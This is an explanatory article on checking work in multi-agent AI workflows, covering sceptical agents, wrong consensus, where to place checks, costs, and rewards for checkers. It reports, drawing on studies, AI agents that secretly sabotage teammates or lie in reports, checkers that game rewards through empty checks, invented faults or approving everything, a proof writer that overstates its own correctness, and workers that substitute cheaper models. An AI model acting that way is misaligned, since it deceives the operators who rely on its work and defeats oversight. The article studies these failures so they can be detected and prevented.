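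Orchestrators can also overlook objections. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* describes tests in which one of four helpers gave harmful advice. When another helper contradicted that advice, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 systems. Among tasks where at least one helper gave unsafe advice, requiring the orchestrator to consult all four cut the share in which it adopted such advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk spread through the workflow fell by only five percentage points. Consulting all four produced more evidence both for and against the bad advice.

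### The cost of more sceptical agents

Agents can also trust too much. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar from its contradictions. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Anthropic argues, without having tested it directly, that a general increase in scepticism would help with the liar but make the groups of four worse, because they need to believe a single agent with unusual information. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measured the harm scepticism can do, using teams of four GPT-5.4 mini agents that made soup in a video game. In some teams, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. The researchers told the other agents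 either to point out bottlenecks or, more aggressively, to identify who was causing them.

| Hidden behaviour of the bad teammate | Soups with the milder instruction | Soups with the sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No bad teammate | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Says one thing and does another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over other agents' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | 2.7 | 4.8 |

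Scepticism helped most against the behaviour that was hardest to trace, but it reduced normal teams' output by 37.5%. Agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. On these figures, even if every bad teammate were of the most damaging kind, the sceptical instruction would be worthwhile only if more than 59% of teams had one. The game ran in real time, so interruptions probably did more harm than they would in a workflow where agents take turns.

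Agents named the bad teammate in 88–97% of episodes, but this was also not enough. Teams recovered best from the type of bad behaviour where messages most often described the problem as well as naming the teammate. A warehouse checker that writes "the Leeds rent is monthly, not yearly" is therefore more useful than one that writes "the rent worker is unreliable".

### How checking can strengthen a wrong consensus

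Deferring to others can be rational. If ten people have examined a rent figure and accepted it, their judgement is probably better evidence than one checker's doubt. But most of the ten may have accepted it because they were deferring too. Economists call this an information cascade. Once earlier choices outweigh anything a newcomer could know, each newcomer copies them and adds no information.

*Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) shows that access to checks can make some wrong cascades more likely. In its example, several firms own machines of the same design, which is equally likely to be faulty or sound. The firms decide in turn whether to replace their machines. Each firm sees the earlier decisions and how its own machine performs, which correctly indicates whether the design is faulty 75% of the time.

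Without any test, if the first firm sees a bad sign, it replaces its machine. Even if the second firm sees a good sign, this only cancels out the bad one, and in the model an undecided firm replaces its machine. Every later firm then replaces its machine too.

Now suppose a firm can pay for a test that proves an existing fault half the time and never gives a false alarm. A firm that proves a fault earns a bounty. The first firm, having seen a bad sign, believes there is a 75% chance of a fault and finds the test worth buying. If the test finds nothing, that chance falls to 60%. Two good signs in a row are then enough for all later firms to keep their machines, even if the design is faulty.

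| | Wrong consensus if the design is faulty | Wrong consensus if the design is sound |
|---|---|---|
| No test available | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| Test available | 14.2% | 0% |

The test is still worthwhile, because it cuts the average chance of a wrong consensus from 19.2% to 7.1%. But it nearly doubles the chance that everyone accepts a faulty machine. A larger bounty can also make wrong acceptance more likely. In another of the paper's examples, doubling the bounty raised the chance of accepting a faulty design from 1 in 9 to 1 in 8, although more firms also found proof.

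In the warehouse job, a checker might suspect that a rent is wrong, search for a mistake and record "checked, nothing found". Later checkers can reasonably take some reassurance from this. But if the rent is wrong and enough of them drop their own doubts, the error will pass with more recorded checks behind it.

### What makes another check worth having

The easiest change is to use a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and that contained 150 planted errors. One review by the same model in a new session found 56 of them. A second such review raised the total to 64, while a second review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85.

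Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since it found 64 errors on its own. On the 145 errors with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. The three Claude runs found between 29 and 56 errors, and the comparison used the best one. A second model probably helps, but a weak one may not, since reviews by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than Claude's own. Asking Claude to review its work again in the same conversation scored lowest of the ten arrangements Song tried.

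In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the orchestrator continued to prefer the bad advice in 24.0% of cases when the correction came from the same model family, but in only 3.3% when it came from a different one.

Hiding earlier verdicts from a checker prevents it from deferring to them. Hiding which model gave each answer also helps. In the same study, this improved 20 of 24 measures across three agent systems, while proving that the labels were genuine increased the harm in all three. But agents that hold different facts still have to share them, as Anthropic's groups of four show. One solution is for each checker to record its verdict and evidence before it sees anyone else's. The orchestrator can then compare the evidence instead of counting votes.

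Even two different models that judge separately can make the same mistake if they read the same misleading listing. A second warehouse checker could instead compare the rent with the landlord's own site. In code review, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) recommends a written specification as the outside reference, because reviewers trained on similar data tend to miss the same faults. It cites a study in which errors in machine-written tests clustered tightly, while people's errors varied widely.

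A less accurate check can still be worth adding if it uses separate evidence. In the example with shared misses, a second copy of the 80% checker catches another 11.9% of all errors. A fully independent check would catch as many with a detection rate of only 60%.

Naming the responsible checker solves the volunteer's dilemma. If everyone knows which checker has to open the listings, the others can rely on it to do so, because it would rather pay $0.20 than lose $1. With ten checkers, the chance that nobody checks then falls from 17% to zero. An operator that wants several checks can give each checker its own source to examine. However, the named checker must gain more from the check than the check costs. The agent in the original warehouse example gains only $0.10 from a $0.20 check, so it would skip the check even if it were the named checker.

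## What checks cost and where to place them

In the warehouse example, a check costs $0.20, which covers the checker's tokens. A check can also delay the agents waiting for the output, flag correct work, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. How serious these problems are depends on the kind of check and where it is placed in the workflow.

### What a single check costs

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, measured how much cost and time one check adds to one output. They compared five kinds of check. In the simplest, the model criticises and revises its own answer. In the others, a larger model writes the criticism, the model answers several times and the most common answer wins, a judge model chooses between two models' answers, or the models debate before a judge decides. On coding tasks, a checked answer cost up to 53.2 times as much as an unchecked one. On instruction-following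 tasks, a checked answer took up to 28.9 times as long.

These are worst cases, and the baseline used little compute because it was a single answer from a model with 8 billion parameters. Some of the checks called a model almost nine times that size. Checks that used more compute were not reliably better, and the best choice differed even between tasks of the same type.

A small model can also do the checking. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a checker with 4 billion parameters reviewed the steps of a coding agent. The agent resolved 76.0% of its tasks, about as many as when a frontier model checked its own steps. This cost 1.28 times as much as working without checks.

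Checks that rewrite answers can make correct answers wrong. On a tool-use benchmark that Ro and colleagues used, the model was right 65.8% of the time without a check. Accuracy fell to 39.7% when a judge model read several attempts and wrote a new answer from them, but rose to 71.4% when the same judge could only pick one of the attempts. The drop probably happened because training as an evaluator had made the judge worse at following formatting instructions.

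In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found similar damage in ChatEval, a workflow in which agents with different roles discuss a problem. They compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 school mathematics problems. The discussion turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 6 wrong answers. In one example, the agents' replies still contained the right answer, but the final output did not.

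A check that revises outputs reduces errors only if

*p* × share of wrong outputs it repairs > (1 − *p*) × share of right outputs it spoils

At the warehouse error rate of 5%, a checker that repairs 80% of errors adds more errors than it removes if it spoils more than 4.2% of correct outputs. A checker is safer if it reports an error and leaves the output unchanged until someone has confirmed the error.

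### One final check or one at every step

An operator could check each of the five warehouse steps or only the finished report. The table gives the average cost per report, assuming for now that repairs are free, checks raise no false alarms, and any faulty report the final check catches is fully corrected.

| Plan | Checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $9.05 | $9.05 |
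| Every step, catching 80% | $1.00 | $1.96 | $2.96 |
| Final check only, catching 80% | $0.20 | $1.81 | $2.01 |
| Final check only, catching 50% | $0.20 | $4.52 | $4.72 |
| Every step, then a final check catching 50% | $1.20 | $0.98 | $2.18 |
| Every step, then a final check catching 80% | $1.20 | $0.39 | $1.59 |

If each step in a five-step workflow has a 5% chance of error, 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of reports are wrong without checks. Checking every step lowers the chance of error in each to 1%, which leaves 4.9% of reports wrong. A single check at the end is cheaper if it catches errors as reliably as the step checks do, because the operator pays for one check instead of five. If it catches only half of the faulty reports, the ones it misses make it more expensive overall. The two plans cost the same when the final check catches about 70%.

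That comparison favors the final check, which can read about 15,000 tokens for $0.20, or 3,000 per step. If it examined each step as thoroughly as a separate check does, it would cost $1.00 and bring the total to $2.81, almost the same as checking every step. Doing both costs less than only checking every step, provided the final checker does not miss the same errors as the step checkers.

Repair costs favour early checks. Suppose redoing a step costs $1. Checking every step catches an error before anyone has built on it, so only one step needs redoing. This adds an average of $0.20 per report, for a total of $3.16. If a final check shows that a report is wrong but not where, the workers must redo all five steps. At 80% detection, this adds an average of $0.90 per report, for a total of $2.91. The final check must then catch 77% of faulty reports, up from 70%, to match the cost of checking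 every step. If redoing a step costs more than about $1.35, checking every step is cheaper even when the final check catches 80%.

A final checker that can identify the faulty step lowers the average repair cost from $0.90 to $0.52, because the workers redo only that step and the steps that depend on it. If the rents are wrong, for example, they redo the rents, the cost table, the comparison and the recommendation, but keep the shipping rates.

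False alarms make less difference to the choice. If each check wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, five checks will flag something in 41% of reports that contain no errors, compared with 10% for one final check. But a false alarm at the end can trigger a full redo, so the extra cost per report is about $0.48 for checks at every step and $0.39 for a single final check.

### How errors become harder to find

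A final check can catch 80% of errors or 50%, depending on what the later steps have done to them. Singh and Pawar tested this in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) on a chain of four agents that analyse company finances. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer looks for inconsistencies without seeing the filings.

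Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's output, mostly dollar amounts changed by 15–40%. After each step, they asked GPT-4o, which also didn't have the filings, to look for suspicious claims. Separately, a simple program compared the figures with reference values.

| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
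| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

In the paper's example, a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes an 8.3% yearly increase and then a sentence about cost pressures. The reviewer approves the sentence because it agrees with the rest of the report. A wrong warehouse rent would pass through the cost table and the recommendation in much the same way.

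If repairs were free and warehouse checks caught 72% of errors at each step but a final check caught only 51%, checking every step would cost $3.72 per report and checking only at the end would cost $4.64. The real gap would be smaller because errors made in the later steps have had less time to become hard to find.

Singh and Pawar then ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, with one check at the end, or with a gate at each of the three handoffs. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with the gates.

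This comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early. No agent came after the end check to correct the errors it reported, whereas each gate passed its corrections to the next agent. The gates also compared figures with reference values, which an operator rarely has. The second and third gates added almost nothing, since the first caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%. Multiplying the gates' miss rates, as the paper's formula does, predicts that 10.6% of errors would escape all three, but 23.1% did because the gates largely missed the same ones.

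The gates added about 0.9 seconds, and only 1 of their 266 interventions rejected a correct figure. But in a third of the interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report. A model that graded reports for internal consistency gave the gated ones 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those with only an end check, so an operator who chose workflows by that score would remove the gates. The grading model had no access to the correct figures, so it could score a fluent report built on a false number above an accurate one with a gap.

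### Which steps to check first

If the budget covers checks on only some of the steps, the operator has to choose which ones to check. To find the most vulnerable steps, Ro and colleagues ran a workflow normally, damaged one step, reran the later steps, and recorded how far the accuracy of the final answer fell. They replaced the step's output with a faulty one in 52.7% of cases, changed its instructions in 28.6%, and removed some or all of the context it had received in 18.7%. They took these proportions from the MAST catalogue of real failures. The experiments covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs.

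Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later agent could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, since a misread instruction can mislead every later agent. Later agents could often correct faults in the middle steps. Middle steps that combined more inputs were more vulnerable, but the number of agents that used a step's output made little difference.

The resulting rule is to check the last step, then the first, then the middle steps in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. For the warehouse report, this means checking the recommendation, then the rents and shipping rates, then the cost table, then the comparison. With the same budget, the rule produced higher accuracy than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

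However, the experiment measured only how much harm a fault does once it happens. Under the break-even rule, the chance of a fault and the chance of catching it matter just as much. If the worker that collects the rents is wrong 10% of the time and the one that writes the recommendation is wrong 1% of the time, the rents should be checked first unless a bad recommendation does ten times as much harm or is much easier to catch.

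Singh and Pawar instead recommend starting with a gate after the first agent. They planted errors only in that agent's output, so their experiment could not show whether the last agent's own mistakes need a check. The two findings are compatible, because facts are easiest to check against their source before another agent transforms them, and the last step still needs a check for its own errors.

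A few well-placed checks can work as well as frequent ones. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, a coding agent checked only as it finished its work resolved 76.6% of tasks, at 1.29 times the cost of running without checks. Those checks covered 4% of its steps. The agent resolved 76.2% when checked while writing the fix (9% of steps) and 75.0% when checked every fifth step (21% of steps). These differences are small, but the extra checks did not raise the share of tasks resolved.

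### Working while the check runs

A check causes less delay if the next agent does not have to wait for it. Sherlock, the system that Ro and colleagues built, starts the later steps at once and runs the check in the background. If the check leaves the output largely unchanged, the system keeps the later work. Otherwise, it discards everything based on the old output and starts again from the corrected version.

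The expected waste is

(1 − *m*) × cost of the later steps and checks already started

where *m* is the share of outputs that the check leaves unchanged. For instruction-following, coding and mathematics tasks, this share was commonly above 60–80%, though for some checks on tool-use tasks it was as low as 10%. In the warehouse job, a check that catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms changes 4% of outputs. If building the cost table costs $1, starting it early wastes an average of $0.04. With false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, the waste rises to about $0.14.

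Sherlock detects changes in an output by comparing the wording of the two versions. This worked fairly well for instructions and tool use but failed for code and mathematics, where the system restarts the later work as a precaution. The warehouse job would also need this precaution, because correcting a yearly rent from $12,000 to $144,000 hardly changes the wording of a table but could change which city wins. Starting early is also unsuitable for a step that nobody can undo, such as sending the report to the client.

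The system also learns which kind of check to use for each task. It scores each option by

accuracy gain − λ × cost

where λ sets how heavily cost counts against accuracy. A larger λ leads it to choose cheaper checks.

The complete Sherlock system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% across three benchmarks compared with running the workflows without checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, a method that searches through many candidate workflow designs. Starting early instead of waiting for every check cut Sherlock's average time to a fully checked result by 48.7% on coding, 30.6% on mathematics and 21.9% on instruction-following. For the slowest mathematics runs, at the 99th percentile, the saving was only 5.5%. All the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or soon after, so they probably made more errors for the checks to catch than current models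 would.

Checking can start even earlier, while an agent is still writing. In *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) propose SeqCV, which carries out subtasks one after another and checks the output after each short run of tokens. It keeps a passage only if several different language models consistently support it. Otherwise, it discards the passage and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Each new subtask builds only on passages that passed the check.

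SeqCV improved accuracy by up to 30% over existing agent systems. Yao and colleagues report that, even though it runs subtasks in sequence, it got more useful work done in the same time than parallel workflows did, because it avoided correcting the same misunderstanding repeatedly. SeqCV accepts a result as correct when the models agree, so an error they all share would pass and later work would build on it.

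### Buying more answers instead of checks

Money spent on a check could instead pay for another attempt at the task. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on mathematics and science problems. In one, a model solved each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. In the other, it produced fewer solutions, checked each one several times, and submitted the one with the best average verdict.

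They measured the computing cost of the second option as

*S* × (1 + λ*V*)

where *S* is the number of solutions, *V* is the number of checks on each, and λ is here the length of a check relative to a solution. Their trained checkers wrote about twice as much as the solver, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with four checks each therefore cost as much as 8 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 72 solutions without checks.

Earlier work had compared checking with voting at equal numbers of solutions, which made checking look efficient. With equal computing budgets, voting usually did better at smaller budgets. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, checking needed 8 times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. For a model trained to reason at length, checking needed 4 times as much computing to match voting and 16 times as much to beat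 it by 2.5%.

Checks were more valuable on hard problems, where they improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms. A good checker can recognise a right answer that appears only once, which a vote would miss. Training the checker cut the computing it needed to reach a given accuracy by up to 16 times. As budgets grew, the best plan increased the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution. For ten times the budget, Singhi and colleagues' estimates imply about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

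Much of this depends on λ, the cost of a check divided by the cost of redoing a step. In the warehouse job, a check costs $0.20 and redoing a step costs $1, so λ is 0.2. Collecting the rents three times and taking a vote would cost $3, compared with $1.20 for collecting them once and checking them. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, as rents can. Three written recommendations will rarely be identical.

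### How team structure changes the bill

Besides checking work, agents in a team use tokens to divide it and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared a single agent with four team structures, across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. In an independent team, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralised team, agents debated with each other. In a centralised team, an orchestrator reviewed the workers' outputs, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with messages between workers.

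| Structure | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Success per token, relative to one agent | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 63% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 35% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 32% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 20% | 5.1 |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate, from the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many times more wrong answers the agents gave. The paper reports only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many failed tasks. The averages in the table imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent, while the other structures failed roughly as many as a single agent. Error amplification on its own did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for the other measures.

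An orchestrator's review therefore seems to prevent much of the damage that splitting the work causes, without making the average team better than one agent. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, where agents could study separate sources, a centralised team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning game where each move depended on the last, it cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Extra agents tended to lower success once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

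Fu and colleagues compared six published multi-agent workflows with a single agent, using GPT-4.1 for all of them. They ran each three times on the same 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks.

| Workflow | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
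| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which improves its agents' prompts by evolutionary search, gained overall accuracy from its extra tokens. The two discussion-based workflows used more tokens than the single agent and did slightly worse overall, but they were still the best choice for some work. ChatEval raised accuracy at following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3%, although it solved only 4.4% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 48.9% for the single agent.

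The order changed again on GAIA, whose tasks require web research and reading files. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and assigns the parts, solved 46.7% of the tasks in a single run, while the single agent solved 37.6% and used more tokens. Both studies compared complete workflows, so their results don't show how much of the cost or benefit came from checking. They suggest that operators should test a workflow against a single agent on their own tasks before adding more discussion.

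### Re-running part of an output

A checker can save money by examining only a sample. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) applies this to the narrow question of whether a worker used the model it was supposed to use. A worker might substitute a cheaper model or insert its own text into the specified model's output.

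Their method works because a language model can reproduce its output exactly when given the same input, settings, software and hardware. The checker gives the same model the original prompt and the output up to some point, has it write the next stretch, and compares the result with the original. In their test, generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, while regenerating its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth of the time. Regenerating 400 tokens took 19.85 seconds.

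If someone has altered only part of the text, the checker has to pick the right part. Suppose the output has *k* segments, *f* of them altered, and each of *q* checkers independently picks *r* segments at random. With C(*k*, *r*) for the number of ways to choose *r* segments from *k*, the chance that at least one checker finds an alteration is

1 − [C(*k* − *f*, *r*) / C(*k*, *r*)]^*q*

If 2 of 20 segments are altered, five checkers that each test one segment have about a 41% chance of finding at least one altered segment. Ten checkers have a 65% chance, or 88% if each tests two segments.

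The last case saves no computing. Ten checkers with two segments each regenerate 20 segments, as many as the output contains. A single checker could regenerate the whole output with the same computing and be certain to find the change. Independent checkers waste effort because they often pick the same segments. One checker that tested ten different segments would find the change 76% of the time, compared with 65% for ten checkers with one segment each. Sampling works best against a worker that has replaced the whole output, since almost any segment will then expose it.

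The method also fails if the worker and the checker run on different hardware. Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of graphics processor and tried to verify it on another, and tiny rounding differences produced mismatches even though nobody had cheated. An operator would have to run workers and checkers on identical equipment.

More importantly, a match shows that the stated model produced the text, not that the text is true. If the warehouse worker used the right model and its output gave a monthly rent as a yearly one, re-running the model would reproduce the mistake. To test the rents themselves, a checker has to reopen the listings. It can reopen a random sample, and the same formula applies. If 2 of 20 rents are wrong, opening 5 listings has a 45% chance of finding at least one wrong rent, and opening 10 has a 76% chance.

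## Rewarding agents for checking and for honest reports

Even when an operator knows which checks are worth doing, agents need a reason to do them. A developer can reward a checker for performing a check, finding a fault, judging an output correctly, or improving the final result, but agents can game each of these rewards.

| What earns the reward | How an agent can game it | In the warehouse job |
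|---|---|---|
| Performing a check | Empty checks | Opens every listing but compares no figures |
| Finding a fault | Invented faults | Calls a correct rent out of date |
| Judging correctly | Approval by default | Approves everything and is right 95% of the time |
| Improving the final result | Credit for luck | Shares the reward for a report that was already right |

Paying for checks works only if the operator can tell a real check from an empty one. Suppose the operator pays $0.11 whenever the log shows that the agent opened the listings, and that opening them without comparing anything costs the agent $0.05. An empty check then leaves the agent with $0.06. A real check costs $0.20 and earns the same $0.11, plus the $0.10 that catching errors is worth to the agent, which leaves $0.01. A larger payment does not help, because both kinds of check earn it. The operator has to pay for something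 that takes work to produce, such as a list showing the figure from each listing next to the figure in the table.

Bounties for faults and scores for correct verdicts have the weaknesses described earlier, though planted errors and balanced scoring can reduce them. Rewarding the final result avoids having to judge the check, but it also rewards luck. *MarsRL* (2025) gives an example with three agents: a solver, a verifier that reports errors, and a corrector that revises the solution. If the verifier wrongly faults a correct solution and the corrector's version is also correct, the verifier earns a reward for a wrong verdict. *MarsRL* instead scores each agent against a reference answer. That works for mathematics problems with known answers, but a new warehouse report has no reference answer.

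### Paying for the difference a check makes

Counterfactual credit needs no separate score for the verdict. It pays the checker

score with the check − score without the check

*From Reasoning to Agentic* calls this a difference reward and traces it to reinforcement learning research that predates language models. In the warehouse job, let an accepted report score 1 and a rejected one 0, and assume for now that the grader notices every error.

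| What happens | With the check | Without it | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents right, checker approves them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rents right, checker raises a false alarm that does no harm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rents right, checker replaces one with a wrong figure | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rents wrong, checker catches the error | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rents wrong, checker misses the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rents wrong and corrected, but shipping rates also wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

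The checker no longer earns anything for reports that would have passed anyway, and the verifier in the *MarsRL* example would get nothing for its false alarm. But the average credit is no larger than before. If the other steps are right, it is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or $0.20 when acceptance is worth $5, which only just covers the cost of the check. With the original grader, which detects half of the errors, the average credit is $0.10, the same as under an ordinary outcome reward.

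*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves in general that subtracting the score obtained without an agent leaves that agent's average learning signal unchanged, as long as the agent cannot influence the subtracted score. Subtraction can make the signal less noisy, so the agent may learn faster, but it cannot make an unprofitable check profitable. That requires a score that reflects more of the user's $40 loss.

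### What training with counterfactual credit achieved

That study trained a pair of agents on mathematics problems. A "Thinker" wrote reasoning, and a "Solver" read it and gave the answer. The Thinker's credit was the pair's score minus the Solver's score working alone. On MATH500, this beat a shared reward for all four models in the main comparison, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on a smaller test, AMC23, ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the method used extra computing to score the Solver alone, so the gains are modest evidence at best.

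Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to removing an agent altogether. The later agents then read a gap where they would normally read a message, so the comparison measures the value of having the agent at all, not of what it wrote. Their method, C3, replaces the message instead. It returns the workflow to the moment before an agent wrote, has the agent write several alternative messages, runs the rest of the workflow from each one, and credits each alternative with

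its average final score − the average final score of the other alternatives

C3 is the only method Zhang found for estimating what an individual message contributed. Chen and colleagues trained a planner and a solver, both based on a 4-billion-parameter model, and repeated the training five times for each method. With C3, the pair scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when every message in a run shared one score and 69.3% when a second model predicted the value of each decision.

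The large gain appeared under a tight limit of 512 tokens per answer. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 only matched the shared score, at 93.4%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 beat the untrained model by an average of 2.26 points over four benchmarks, compared with 1.17 for the method with predicted values. That comparison used one trained model per method.

C3 reduces the computation needed to rerun workflows by regenerating only what comes after the message in question. Generating two plans with four solutions each takes 10 messages, while eight separate runs take 16. In the longer setting, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the method with predicted values.

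The credit becomes less reliable when a message has little effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and compared how each half ranked the alternatives for the first agent's message. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 when they added a verifier as a third, and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Checks in the warehouse job would have a similar problem because the rents are right 95% of the time, so most of the checker's alternatives would lead to the same result and earn no credit. If the checker has already learned to approve everything, its alternatives are all approvals, and C3 has nothing better to reinforce. Planted errors would help with the first of these problems, alternatives that lead to the same result, by creating more cases in which the verdict matters.

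C3 also requires a complete record of what the agents read, including tool results and stored memory. If a listing changes between the original run and the rerun, the scores may differ because of that change rather than the message.

Neither study trained an agent whose job was to check others. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) comes closer, with critics that comment on an agent's work in progress. In one experiment on 20 tasks, the critics' reward was the agent's result with their comments minus its average result without them. This penalised harmful comments early in training and improved results at first, but performance later fell below that of critics rewarded for the final result alone. The experiment was too small to show which reward is better. The main experiments kept the simpler reward, which needs no extra runs.

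### How a checker can profit from invented faults

A developer can also reward the quality of the check directly. The most detailed example is DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) developed it because a model rewarded for correct final answers can still reach them by faulty reasoning. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare.

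They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then trained a checker to describe any faults in a proof and give it a score. Its reward was

*R*(format) × (1 − |checker's score − expert's score|)

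where *R*(format) is 1 if the checker follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward depends only on the score, not on the reasons for it. If a proof deserves 0, a checker that gives it 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes does not exist. For example, it might object to a valid step and miss the step that fails. A writer would then try to repair the wrong part of the proof.

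Shao and colleagues countered this with a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier. Mathematicians rated a set of the first checker's reports, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The first checker's reward became

*R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta)

where *R*(score) is the term for accuracy in the previous formula and *R*(meta) is the meta-verifier's rating. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with an invented fault now earns nothing if the meta-verifier spots the invention.

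The average rating of the checker's reports on proofs held back from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both those ratings and the reward, so some of the rise could come from the checker learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly. The meta-verifier mainly rates the faults a report names, so only the accuracy term discourages a checker from missing a fault.

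It is easier to judge whether a reported fault is real than to find one, and Shao and colleagues used this to automate the labelling of new proofs. The checker examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every report of a fault. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier upheld enough reports that gave that score, and a score of 1 if no valid fault was found. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

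### Rewarding a writer for admitting faults

The model that writes the proofs had a different problem. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both parts of the reply:

*R* = *R*(format) × (0.76 × *R*(proof) + 0.24 × *R*(self-assessment))

*R*(proof) is the checker's score for the proof. *R*(self-assessment) is the accuracy of the writer's own score, measured against the checker's, times the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's analysis. If the analysis gets full marks wherever the writer's score is accurate, the rewards are as follows:

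| Checker's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer whose proof has failed receives a reward of 0.24 if it admits the failure and 0 if it presents the proof as correct. Repairing the proof before submitting it raises the reward to 1.00, so the writer also has a strong incentive to look for faults while it can still fix them.

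The formula rewards only some kinds of honesty. A writer that is 60% sure its proof is complete, and expects a score of 0 if it isn't, gets a higher reward on average by claiming 1 than by claiming a cautious 0.5. If the writer knows of a fault that the checker has missed, admitting it can lower the writer's reward by up to 0.24, because the score it gives itself then differs from the checker's. The formula therefore rewards agreeing with the checker, which amounts to honesty only where the checker is right.

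The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its own work.

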